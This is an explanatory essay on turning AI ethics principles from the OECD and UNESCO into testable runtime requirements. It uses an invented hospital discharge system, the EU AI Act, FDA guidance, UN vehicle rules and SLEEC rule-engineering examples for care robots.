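# Turning AI ethics principles into requirements on how AI systems decide

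## What the principles say and what they leave undecided

AI ethics principles are public statements of what artificial intelligence should respect or achieve, such as safety, fairness, transparency or human oversight. Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have published hundreds of them, most since 2016, and they tend to cover every kind of system, from programs that recommend films to programs that read X-rays. An operational requirement specifies what a particular system must do in stated conditions, precisely enough that someone can test whether the system did it. For the principle "AI should be safe", one such requirement might be "Give no advice on a patient whose blood pressure reading is more than an hour old". How much work it takes to turn principles into requirements depends on what the principles already settle.

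Two texts have the backing of many governments. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers of the OECD, a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in 2024, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021.

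Neither the OECD recommendation nor the UNESCO one is legally binding. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to carry out, and UNESCO asks its members to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". Both bodies address mainly states and organisations, but they also offer guidance to "AI actors", a term that can include individual engineers.

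### The wording that bears on single decisions

Both texts are mostly about policy on research funding, education and international cooperation. Only a few provisions address what happens when a system produces an output about someone.

Four provisions in the OECD text are relevant to how AI systems decide. Under 1.2(b), AI actors should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse and use outside the intended purpose. Under 1.3, they should tell people what a system can and cannot do and when they are dealing with one. They should also explain in plain terms what led to an output, "where feasible and useful", and give anyone it adversely affects the information needed to challenge it. Under 1.4, systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" safety risks,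 and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing "undue harm". Under 1.5, AI actors should manage risk at every phase of a system's life and keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later analyse an output. It is unclear whether "decisions" here means each output or only the choices of the people who built and ran the system.

UNESCO comes closer to addressing individual cases. Paragraph 25 limits the use of AI to what a legitimate aim requires and calls for risk assessment wherever harm is possible. Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, and to decisions that may be a matter of life and death. Paragraph 35 requires that responsibility can always be attributed to a person or a legal entity. Paragraph 36 allows people to cede control to AI in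 limited contexts but adds that, as a rule, they should not cede life and death decisions. Paragraph 40 requires a meaningful explanation of any decision whose effect on the user is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk, and paragraph 43 calls for audit, impact assessment and traceability. Paragraph 123(e), on health, reserves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment for humans, with AI assisting.

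Paragraph 26 is the closest either text comes to an operational requirement, because it has a condition and a consequence. It still leaves much undecided when applied to a case.

### A hospital that wants to send patients home

This example uses an invented hospital and illustrative figures. Each year, the hospital's emergency department sees 10,000 patients whom staff must decide whether to send home or keep in. Of these, 200 (2%) have a serious illness that would be missed if they were sent home, such as an early heart attack that looks like indigestion. The hospital installs an AI system that reads the notes, vital signs and test results, estimates the chance of such an illness, and advises whether the patient can go home. A doctor signs the discharge.

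Accuracy alone is a poor guide here. A system that always advised "home" would be right about 98% of patients (9,800 out of 10,000), but it would send home all 200 patients it was meant to identify.

Discharging a patient with an undetected heart attack may well be a matter of life and death, so paragraph 26 seems to apply, and the doctor's signature seems to satisfy it. UNESCO does not distinguish between a doctor who signs after ten minutes with the file and one who clicks "accept" on the fortieth recommendation of a night shift. It also gives no probability of death above which a decision "may involve" life and death. Almost every discharge from an emergency department carries some small chance of death, so on a literal reading the paragraph covers them all.

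### The point of decision

The gap is easiest to see at the point of decision, the moment after a system has produced an output and before that output takes effect. A test that someone places here, while the system is operating, is a runtime check. Suppose the hospital's system has just put a patient's risk at 0.7% and the doctor's screen is still blank. Four things can happen next:

- The system acts. The advice "can go home" appears on the screen.
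- It asks for more, perhaps a repeat blood test or a list of the patient's medicines.
- It defers, which means that it passes the case to a person or another system for decision. Here that might be a senior doctor.
- It abstains. It gives no answer, and the patient goes through the department as if the hospital had never bought the system.

Deferring and abstaining are easy to confuse. When a system defers a case, someone receives it and knows it needs a decision, but a system can abstain without anyone noticing.

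Neither the OECD nor UNESCO indicates which of the four is right at 0.7%. Deciding that requires a threshold, a level of estimated risk or confidence at which the system's action changes. With a threshold of 1%, the system advises this patient to go home, and with a threshold of 0.1% it does not. If the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, then among every 1,000 patients it advises to go home, at most about 10 will be seriously ill under the 1% threshold and at most about 1 under the 0.1% threshold. A hospital could adopt either threshold and maintain in good faith that its system posed no "unreasonable" risk.

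Under the stricter threshold, the system decides fewer cases and the doctors decide more. Engineers describe this trade-off with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides by itself or, for an advisory system, the share on which it gives advice. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the hospital's system advised on 6,000 of the 10,000 patients and was wrong about 12 of them, its coverage would be 60% and its selective risk 0.2%. The principles set no minimum for coverage and no maximum for selective risk.

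The principles don't list any checks either. A context check tests whether the facts, authority and circumstances behind an action are present, current and within the intended use. For example, someone might want the system to confirm, before it gives advice, that the test results are present and recent and that the patient is of a kind it was built for. The OECD comes close to this when it mentions uses outside the intended purpose, but a system built only for adults could meet a general duty to have safeguards without checking the patient's age. The hospital might also want to set required conditions, which must hold whatever else favours the action. One might be that no patient with chest pain is advised to go home without a heart tracing, however low the estimated risk. Neither text supplies any required conditions for an individual output.

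Neither text covers when a system should wait for more information. If a second blood test is due in two hours and could change the answer, advice given now is a premature output, meaning the system produced it before gathering information that was needed and available. Advice that flips when a nurse rewords the same note is an unstable output. "Function appropriately" presumably rules out the worst cases of both, but it doesn't specify anything a tester could measure.

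Much of this openness comes from the phrase "appropriate to the context", which qualifies the OECD provisions on oversight, information and traceability and recurs in UNESCO's paragraphs 25, 26, 38 and 40. The phrase is sensible, since a film recommender and a discharge system need different oversight. But someone has to judge what is appropriate in each context, and neither the OECD nor UNESCO says who that is.

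### Evidence on what principles change

The OECD and UNESCO texts are typical in this. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of guidelines and coded their contents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The researchers also found differences in what each principle meant, why it mattered, to whom it applied and how to put it into practice. The hospital faces one of the conflicts they found. Some guidelines call for avoiding harm at all costs, which taken literally would stop the hospital from sending anyone home, while others call for balancing risks against benefits.

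Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, did a similar review of 200 documents from 37 countries. They classed 96% as normative, meaning that the documents set out norms or recommendations. Only 2%, or about four documents, offered practical tools for applying those norms, even though a self-assessment survey was enough to count. Some 98% were guidance without legal force. Since 129 of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, the count is weak evidence about tools published more recently. Both reviews also measure only what guidelines contain, and a vague guideline could in theory still change what people build.

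AI guidelines had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics, which had worked tolerably well in medicine. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave reasons to doubt that they would work as well in AI development. He argued that medicine has four things AI development lacks: a common aim together with a legal duty to put the patient first, a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for translating principles into practice, and accountability through licences, boards and malpractice law. Doctors rarely consult high-level principles at the bedside, because they can follow hospital policies and precedents from earlier cases that already put those principles into practice.

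The third item matters most here. Mittelstadt argues that nobody can deduce a requirement from a principle alone, because each step from principle to requirement also depends on the technology, the use and local norms. Each step involves a new value judgement that needs its own justification, so agreement among dozens of governments on "safety" is no reason to choose a threshold of 1% over 0.1%. This seems right, and it does not depend on the comparison with medicine. That comparison fits less well, because the invented hospital is itself part of medicine and its doctors can lose their licences, while the company that sold it the system may face no equivalent discipline.

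Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis from outside computing, which found that merely having a written code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a code of ethics changes the decisions programmers make. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large professional body whose code is meant to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 78, learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.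 The other 90 learned only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then worked through 11 short dilemmas, many adapted from real posts on a programmers' forum, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' choices in any of the 11 dilemmas. In one dilemma, the tempting option was to copy company data to a personal drive to work at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose this option, as did 6 of the 56 who had not.

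This is decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 8 of 29 students with the code and 15 of 34 without it picked the same option, a gap that might have been statistically significant in a bigger sample. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one, and it recorded only what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues note that earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical choices when a code was present. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen emissions scandal behind one of the dilemmas, and none of them was willing to write the software that cheats the test. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing. Remembering a real case may influence decisions more than a general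 rule does, though students who follow such news may also differ in other ways.

### Why the texts are abstract

The OECD and UNESCO knew that their texts were general. The OECD describes its aim as a standard "implementable and flexible enough to stand the test of time", and a text full of numbers would have been hard for 47 adherents to sign and would have aged quickly. UNESCO acknowledges that its members differ in readiness, and wants policies to reflect each state's circumstances and priorities. It expects its principles to conflict in practice and prescribes a "contextual assessment" when they do. It leaves the missing numbers for others to set later, calling in paragraph 64 on states and international bodies to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency".

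According to *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, detailed implementation guidelines began to appear after 2020, once governments had their principles in place. Principles can be useful even before such guidelines exist. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors treat its declared principles as a "North Star" and, before a system's release, examine how it might fail to meet them. Even Mittelstadt grants that vague concepts can, at best, leave room to specify requirements to suit the context, but he worries that they can equally well hide a disagreement that nobody then resolves.

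The reply is a sound defence of the OECD and UNESCO, because no single threshold could suit both a film recommender and an emergency department, and any that they set would be wrong for nearly everybody. But the reply does not help the hospital, whose system will use some threshold whether or not anyone chose it. Software that reports the more likely of two outcomes has a threshold of 50%, so it would advise sending home a patient with a 40% chance of serious illness.

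## What laws and standards already require

Some governments have written binding rules for AI. The main general example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which sets duties according to how risky a system is. The duties that matter at the point of decision apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists product safety laws, including the EU's law on medical devices. This applies if the system is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale.

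The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops and sells a system, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the invented example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The discharge software would very likely be a medical device, because doctors would use its output for diagnosis, and therefore high-risk under Annex I. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, so a regulator might place the software there instead.

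### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and take measures against them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this or how much risk is acceptable, so in practice the provider judges first.

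Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, so the provider can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But the article lets the provider decide how high to set the pass mark, which applies to a test of the whole system. Suppose the software company decides its product must catch 95% of seriously ill patients. If the software then advised on all 200 such patients who come to the hospital each year, it could recommend sending 10 of them home and still meet that pass mark. With a pass mark of 99%, it could recommend sending 2 home. The company could also meet either pass mark with software that never checks whether a patient's test results have arrived.

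Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Software that always advised "home" could truthfully declare an accuracy of 98%, although Article 9 should stop a provider from relying on an unsuitable metric. The duty of consistency probably covers advice that flips when a nurse rewords a note, but Article 15 sets no limit on how often that may happen. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers "may" achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, so a system that hands over to a doctor when its data feed breaks is permitted but not required. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in these provisions.

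Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. "When appropriate", they must also cover performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data. All of this information describes the system in general. A doctor might learn from the instructions that the software does worse with patients over 80, but the article does not expressly require the provider to show how uncertain the estimate is for a particular patient. A lawyer could argue that such a display is sometimes necessary, because Article 13 also requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately.

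Article 14, on human oversight, deals most directly with single decisions. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation" and to halt the whole system safely, for example with a stop button.

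These are powers for the overseer. The doctor must be able to reject the advice "can go home", but the article does not require the software to hold that advice back or the doctor to look at the file before signing. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, found that the duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act concentrates on providers and deals poorly with design and context as causes of the bias. On a night shift, the context would include how many patients are waiting, which the hospital controls and the software company does not. Even a willing regulator would need a way to measure whether oversight was effective, a problem that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses.

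Article 14 does contain one numerical rule. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule still has the form of an operational requirement, because an inspector can check the records for two names. The Act has no such rule for medicine, but one for the hospital might be that no patient with chest pain goes home until two doctors have separately read the heart tracing.

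Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. This is fairly close to a context check, but a hospital could comply by reviewing its data feeds once a year, without running a check for each patient. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, so an investigator could later find out what the software advised.

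### When the duties begin

None of these articles binds anyone yet. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 113 to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The hospital's supplier therefore has until August 2028 if its software counts only as a medical device, but perhaps only until December 2027 if a regulator treats it as triage software.

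A supplier that lawfully sells the first copy of a product before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without additional obligations, until it significantly changes the design. Software companies often update their products every few weeks, so the length of this grace period will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The 2024 Act also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could affect public hospitals.

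The amendments also add Article 2(13), which allows limits on the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for Annex I products where the sector's own law protects people at least as well. The European Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The legislators have already moved machinery largely out of the Act and into the machinery rules, where the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements.

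Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it requires too little could still agree that the changes mainly bring delay, since the wording of Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 has the same gaps as before.

Older EU laws already apply to AI systems. Medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible and to show that a device's benefits outweigh them. Data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A hospital falls outside that restriction if a doctor really makes the decision, but it might not if the doctor always clicks "accept". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision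 if the lender relies on it heavily.

### The missing standards

The AI Act's drafters expected technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. If a provider follows a listed ("harmonised") standard, regulators presume that it has met the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them has to show compliance some other way.

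The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exception, they could publish a draft without a final vote if it got a positive result when sent out for comment, leaving the comments for the next version. This saves months, but the first versions may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

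By October 2026 the Official Journal listed one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises itself, including its procedures and responsibilities, so it doesn't specify what the hospital supplier's software must do with a patient at 0.7% risk. The risk management standard, which bears on Article 9, was still a draft in May, when CEN and CENELEC circulated it for comment as *AI Risk Management* (2026). The first part of another May draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging.

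Even the finished standards are unlikely to contain the hospital's threshold, since they have to suit recruitment software as well as medical software. At most they can tell a provider how to set and justify one. If the standards do settle such matters, their drafters will be making choices that legislators left open. This gives some weight to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), in which the European Ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, called on 27 November for more openness about how these standards are developed.

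### Medical devices in the United States

Sector regulators can be more specific because each deals with one kind of product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices may go on sale. Its guidance documents are recommendations, but a company that ignores them has to persuade the agency by other means.

A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from FDA regulation if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing, does not qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The agency treats urgent decisions as a reason to regulate, because a clinician in a hurry may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

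The 2022 version of that guidance already dealt with individual outputs, recommending that exempt software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data to the clinician. This is much closer to a context check than anything in the AI Act's four articles. If the hospital's software followed this recommendation, it would show that the second blood test was missing, though it could still advise "can go home" beside the warning. For AI that does count as a device, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that companies report performance for relevant groups of patients, with confidence intervals. These intervals show how precisely a study has measured performance across many patients, not the uncertainty about any one patient.

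Numerical targets appear when the FDA reviews a particular device. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published the trial that year. Before it began, the researchers set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share without it whom the system clears). They enrolled 900 patients and measured a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The system abstains when the photographs are too poor, and its coverage (the share of patients for whom it gave a result) was about 96%. These numbers apply to one device and one disease, and none of them would transfer to the discharge software.

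### Automated driving

The most detailed rules on when a system may act are in the United Nations vehicle regulations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on a motorway. In countries that apply the regulation, manufacturers must comply with it to get such a system approved.

The driver can switch the system on only if several conditions all hold. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have no fault that affects its operation, and the data recorder must be working. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier against oncoming traffic. Each condition is strictly required, so an excellent view of the road can't make up for an unfastened belt. The driver counts as available only if the system has detected at least two separate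 signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds.

When the system reaches its limits, the regulation also requires it to prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system slows the car to a stop with the hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the prompt before starting this manoeuvre, but it may start sooner if there is a severe fault. An inspector can test these requirements on a track with a stopwatch.

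Yet the regulation gives no figure for how confident the system must be that the shape ahead is a motorcycle. It requires more generally that the system not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, a standard that needs about as much interpretation as the OECD's "unreasonable" risk. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles does suggest a figure for overall risk, one death per 10 million hours of operation. That figure is only indicative and covers the vehicles' general performance, so engineers would still have to work out what it implies for a single decision to brake.

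Motorway driving is also an unusually easy case for such rules, because the task is narrow and a stopped car is usually safer than one with a faulty system, although stopping in a live lane can also be dangerous. The hospital has no such simple fallback, since keeping in every patient whose case is doubtful would fill the beds and delay care for others. It could still copy the form of the driving rules by listing the conditions for giving advice, defining when a doctor is available, and setting a time limit for the handover.

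### Rules for organisations

Four other well-known instruments govern how organisations manage AI. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* takes a process the OECD already recommends to companies in other industries and applies it to AI. A company should build responsible conduct into its policies, look for harms it might cause or contribute to, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report publicly, and help put right any harm done. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire, mainly for public bodies that are buying AI systems. The buyer describes the system and the people it may affect, then works through questions based on UNESCO's principles, ideally before signing a contract.

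ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The standard lists possible controls, and an organisation may omit some if it justifies leaving them out.

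The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary and groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It touches on how a system behaves by recommending that organisations document the system's "knowledge limits" and show that it can fail safely, particularly beyond those limits. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk is too much.

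An organisation could follow all four and still run a system with no runtime check. Suppose the hospital's supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its impact assessment lists missed heart attacks as a serious risk, a named manager is responsible for that risk, and a committee reviews complaints every three months. The software still advises "can go home" for a patient whose blood test never reached it. An auditor could find every procedure in order, because the supplier had judged staff training sufficient to control the risk. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody notices the gap and adds a check, and NIST's recommendation on failing safely supports adding one. But the certificate is evidence about the supplier's procedures, and it gives the hospital little reason to assume that the check exists.

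The table compares the instruments on the points that matter when a system is about to act.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Uncertainty | Context | Human review | Does it give a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 13–15 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Declared accuracy of the whole system | Stated purpose and relevant input data | People must be able to override and stop the system | Two people to confirm a biometric identification; none for accuracy or risk |
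| FDA guidance | Nobody directly, but it shapes device reviews | Confidence intervals for measured performance | Warnings about missing or unexpected data | Clinicians can review the basis of advice from exempt software | No general figure; targets differ by device |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Manufacturers seeking approval where it applies | No required confidence level | List of conditions for switching on | Driver must be available to take over | Yes, including 10 seconds for a handover |
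| OECD due diligence guidance | Nobody; voluntary | Part of a general search for harms | Depends on the company's own assessment | Depends on the company's own assessment | No |
| UNESCO impact assessment | Nobody, unless a public body adopts it | Part of the assessment before purchase | Questions about the use and the people affected | Questions about oversight | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Depends on the organisation's risk assessment | Documented intended use | Organisation assigns the roles | No |
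| NIST framework | Nobody; voluntary | Documented knowledge limits | Documented setting and purpose | Defined oversight processes | No |

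## Turning a principle into a rule that can be tested

Even with good procedures, somebody at the supplier or the hospital has to write the check into the software. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do, has a method for turning principles like those of the OECD and UNESCO into SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. A SLEEC rule has the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z". *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) introduced these rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) set out a procedure that runs from the principles to a finished system.

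### The five stages

1. Developers list the system's capabilities, meaning what it can detect and what it can do.
2. Stakeholders such as users, lawyers, ethicists, regulators and developers turn principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Analysts check the rules for faults, such as contradictions, and repair them together with the stakeholders.
4. Engineers build the rules into the system, both in its training data and as guardrails that run alongside it.
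5. Engineers verify that the design obeys the rules before anyone deploys it.

The capabilities come first because a rule can only refer to things the system can detect or do. They also affect which norms matter. A camera that lets a robot notice a fall can also film visitors, which raises privacy concerns. A robot that can tell when someone is ill ought to have a way to get help, so the developers may have to add one.

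A team that gets stuck goes back to an earlier stage, and if that doesn't help, it stops the project. Calinescu and colleagues regard a cancelled project as a good outcome, because it keeps a system that would violate human norms out of use. A company that has already spent its budget may find this harder to accept than a university.

### From autonomy to assent

No sensor measures autonomy, so Townsend and colleagues use a proxy, which is something the system can detect that carries part of the principle's meaning. Their proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which a robot can detect through voice recognition.

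Their starting list of principles comes mainly from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who named seven basic duties, including keeping promises, avoiding harm and doing good. They add others from law, professional codes and AI guidelines. They leave the list unranked because they think the most important principle differs from one situation to the next.

The main example is a robot that helps people dress at home. In the first version of one rule, the robot opens the curtains whenever the user asks, which respects the user's autonomy. The stakeholders then add an exception for privacy. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. A refusal might badly upset some users, so the stakeholders add a second exception. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

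Each exception records a decision that one principle outweighs another in a particular situation. Mittelstadt argues that nobody can deduce such value judgements from the principles. People still have to make them, but the method puts them in writing, where a user or a regulator can object.

### The meaning of "unless"

Everyday language is too loose for a computer here. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". If Ana is not in Rome, she attends. If she is in Rome, the sentence leaves open what she does, since she might join remotely. So each exception needs its own instruction, introduced by "in which case". With those instructions, the curtain rule translates into three statements of ordinary logic:

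- If the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain why.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

Standard software can then work out the robot's obligation from its sensor readings.

The order of the exceptions also matters, and so does the convention for reading them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine rules for a robot that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. In one rule, when a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, with three exceptions. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused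 a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient stops early because of pain and the robot has not yet encouraged them. De Sanctis and colleagues intend an exception to apply only if all the earlier ones do, so the robot responds to the pain by encouraging the patient. They chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software. Under the convention Calinescu and colleagues describe, the robot follows the last exception that is true, so it alerts the nurse. Because the same wording produces different behaviour under each convention, a team has to choose one before it can test the rule.

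### A robot that should call for help

Calinescu and colleagues work through their procedure with ALMI, a prototype robot that assists a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It helps with cooking a simple pasta dish, and it can call emergency support after a fall or a fire. Three of its rules are, in plain words:

- R1: At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case remind them later.
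- R2: When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: When someone is lying on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case make no such call for 4 minutes.

R3 protects autonomy, using assent as a proxy for it. The ban on calling lasts four minutes in the paper's table but three in its discussion. The times below use the table's figure.

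Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and says no when the robot offers to call for help. R3 forbids a call until 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm sounds, and R2 requires a call by 12:03, so the robot cannot obey both rules. The same clash happens whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, because R3's ban then covers the whole period R2 allows for the call. If the alarm sounded at 12:03, the robot could obey both rules by calling between 12:04 and 12:05.

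Calinescu and colleagues resolve the clash by cutting the ban to one minute. Even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot can make the call between 12:01 and 12:02. The rules no longer contradict each other, but a refusal that was about a fall may still make the robot wait a minute before reporting a fire. An explicit exception for smoke would remove the delay. The researchers do give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how to build the rules into the robot.

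R3 has a second and worse fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, and R3 treats a missing "yes" as a refusal. The robot must not call for help during the first four minutes, and afterwards no rule requires it to. To repair this, the researchers limit the ban to people who are responsive. That requires a new capability, so the team has to return to the first stage. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and check for a reaction. With both repairs, the rule becomes:

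- R3′: When someone is lying on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case make no such call for 1 minute.

R3′ is much better, but it still has gaps. Its ban on calling expires after one minute, so the robot may then call even if the person clearly refused. Someone who only groans may count as responsive without having assented, in which case the robot never has to call. The repair could also be lost when the system is built. The researchers describe the finished guardrail as blocking the call unless the person assents, and they don't mention responsiveness, so an engineer who followed that description literally would reintroduce the original fault.

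For the last stage, the researchers imagine a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. Verification software checks a model of this design against R3 and returns a sequence of events that breaks the rule. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, three minutes pass before the robot stops, two more pass before the user agrees, and the call comes a minute too late. This check covers only the model, so someone still has to test how often the real robot fails to notice a fall.

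### Finding faults by machine

A person can spot the faults in three rules by reading them carefully. With thirty rules this becomes difficult, so researchers have written software that searches for faults. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate a whole set of rules into logic, and a program then looks for sequences of events that the rules permit. They define four kinds of fault:

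- Conflict: a situation can arise in which the system cannot obey all the rules.
- Redundancy: a rule adds nothing to the others.
- Over-restrictiveness: the rules forbid something the system needs to be able to do.
- Insufficiency: the system can obey every rule and still do something the stakeholders want to prevent.

In one example of over-restrictive rules, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. Together, these rules require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but the stakeholders also want it to stay for at least 30.

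The program can find conflicts and redundancies without being told what the system must be able to do and what it must never do, but it needs this information to find over-restrictiveness and insufficiency. For example, it will detect that R3 makes the robot abandon unconscious people only if somebody has stated that the robot should be able to help them.

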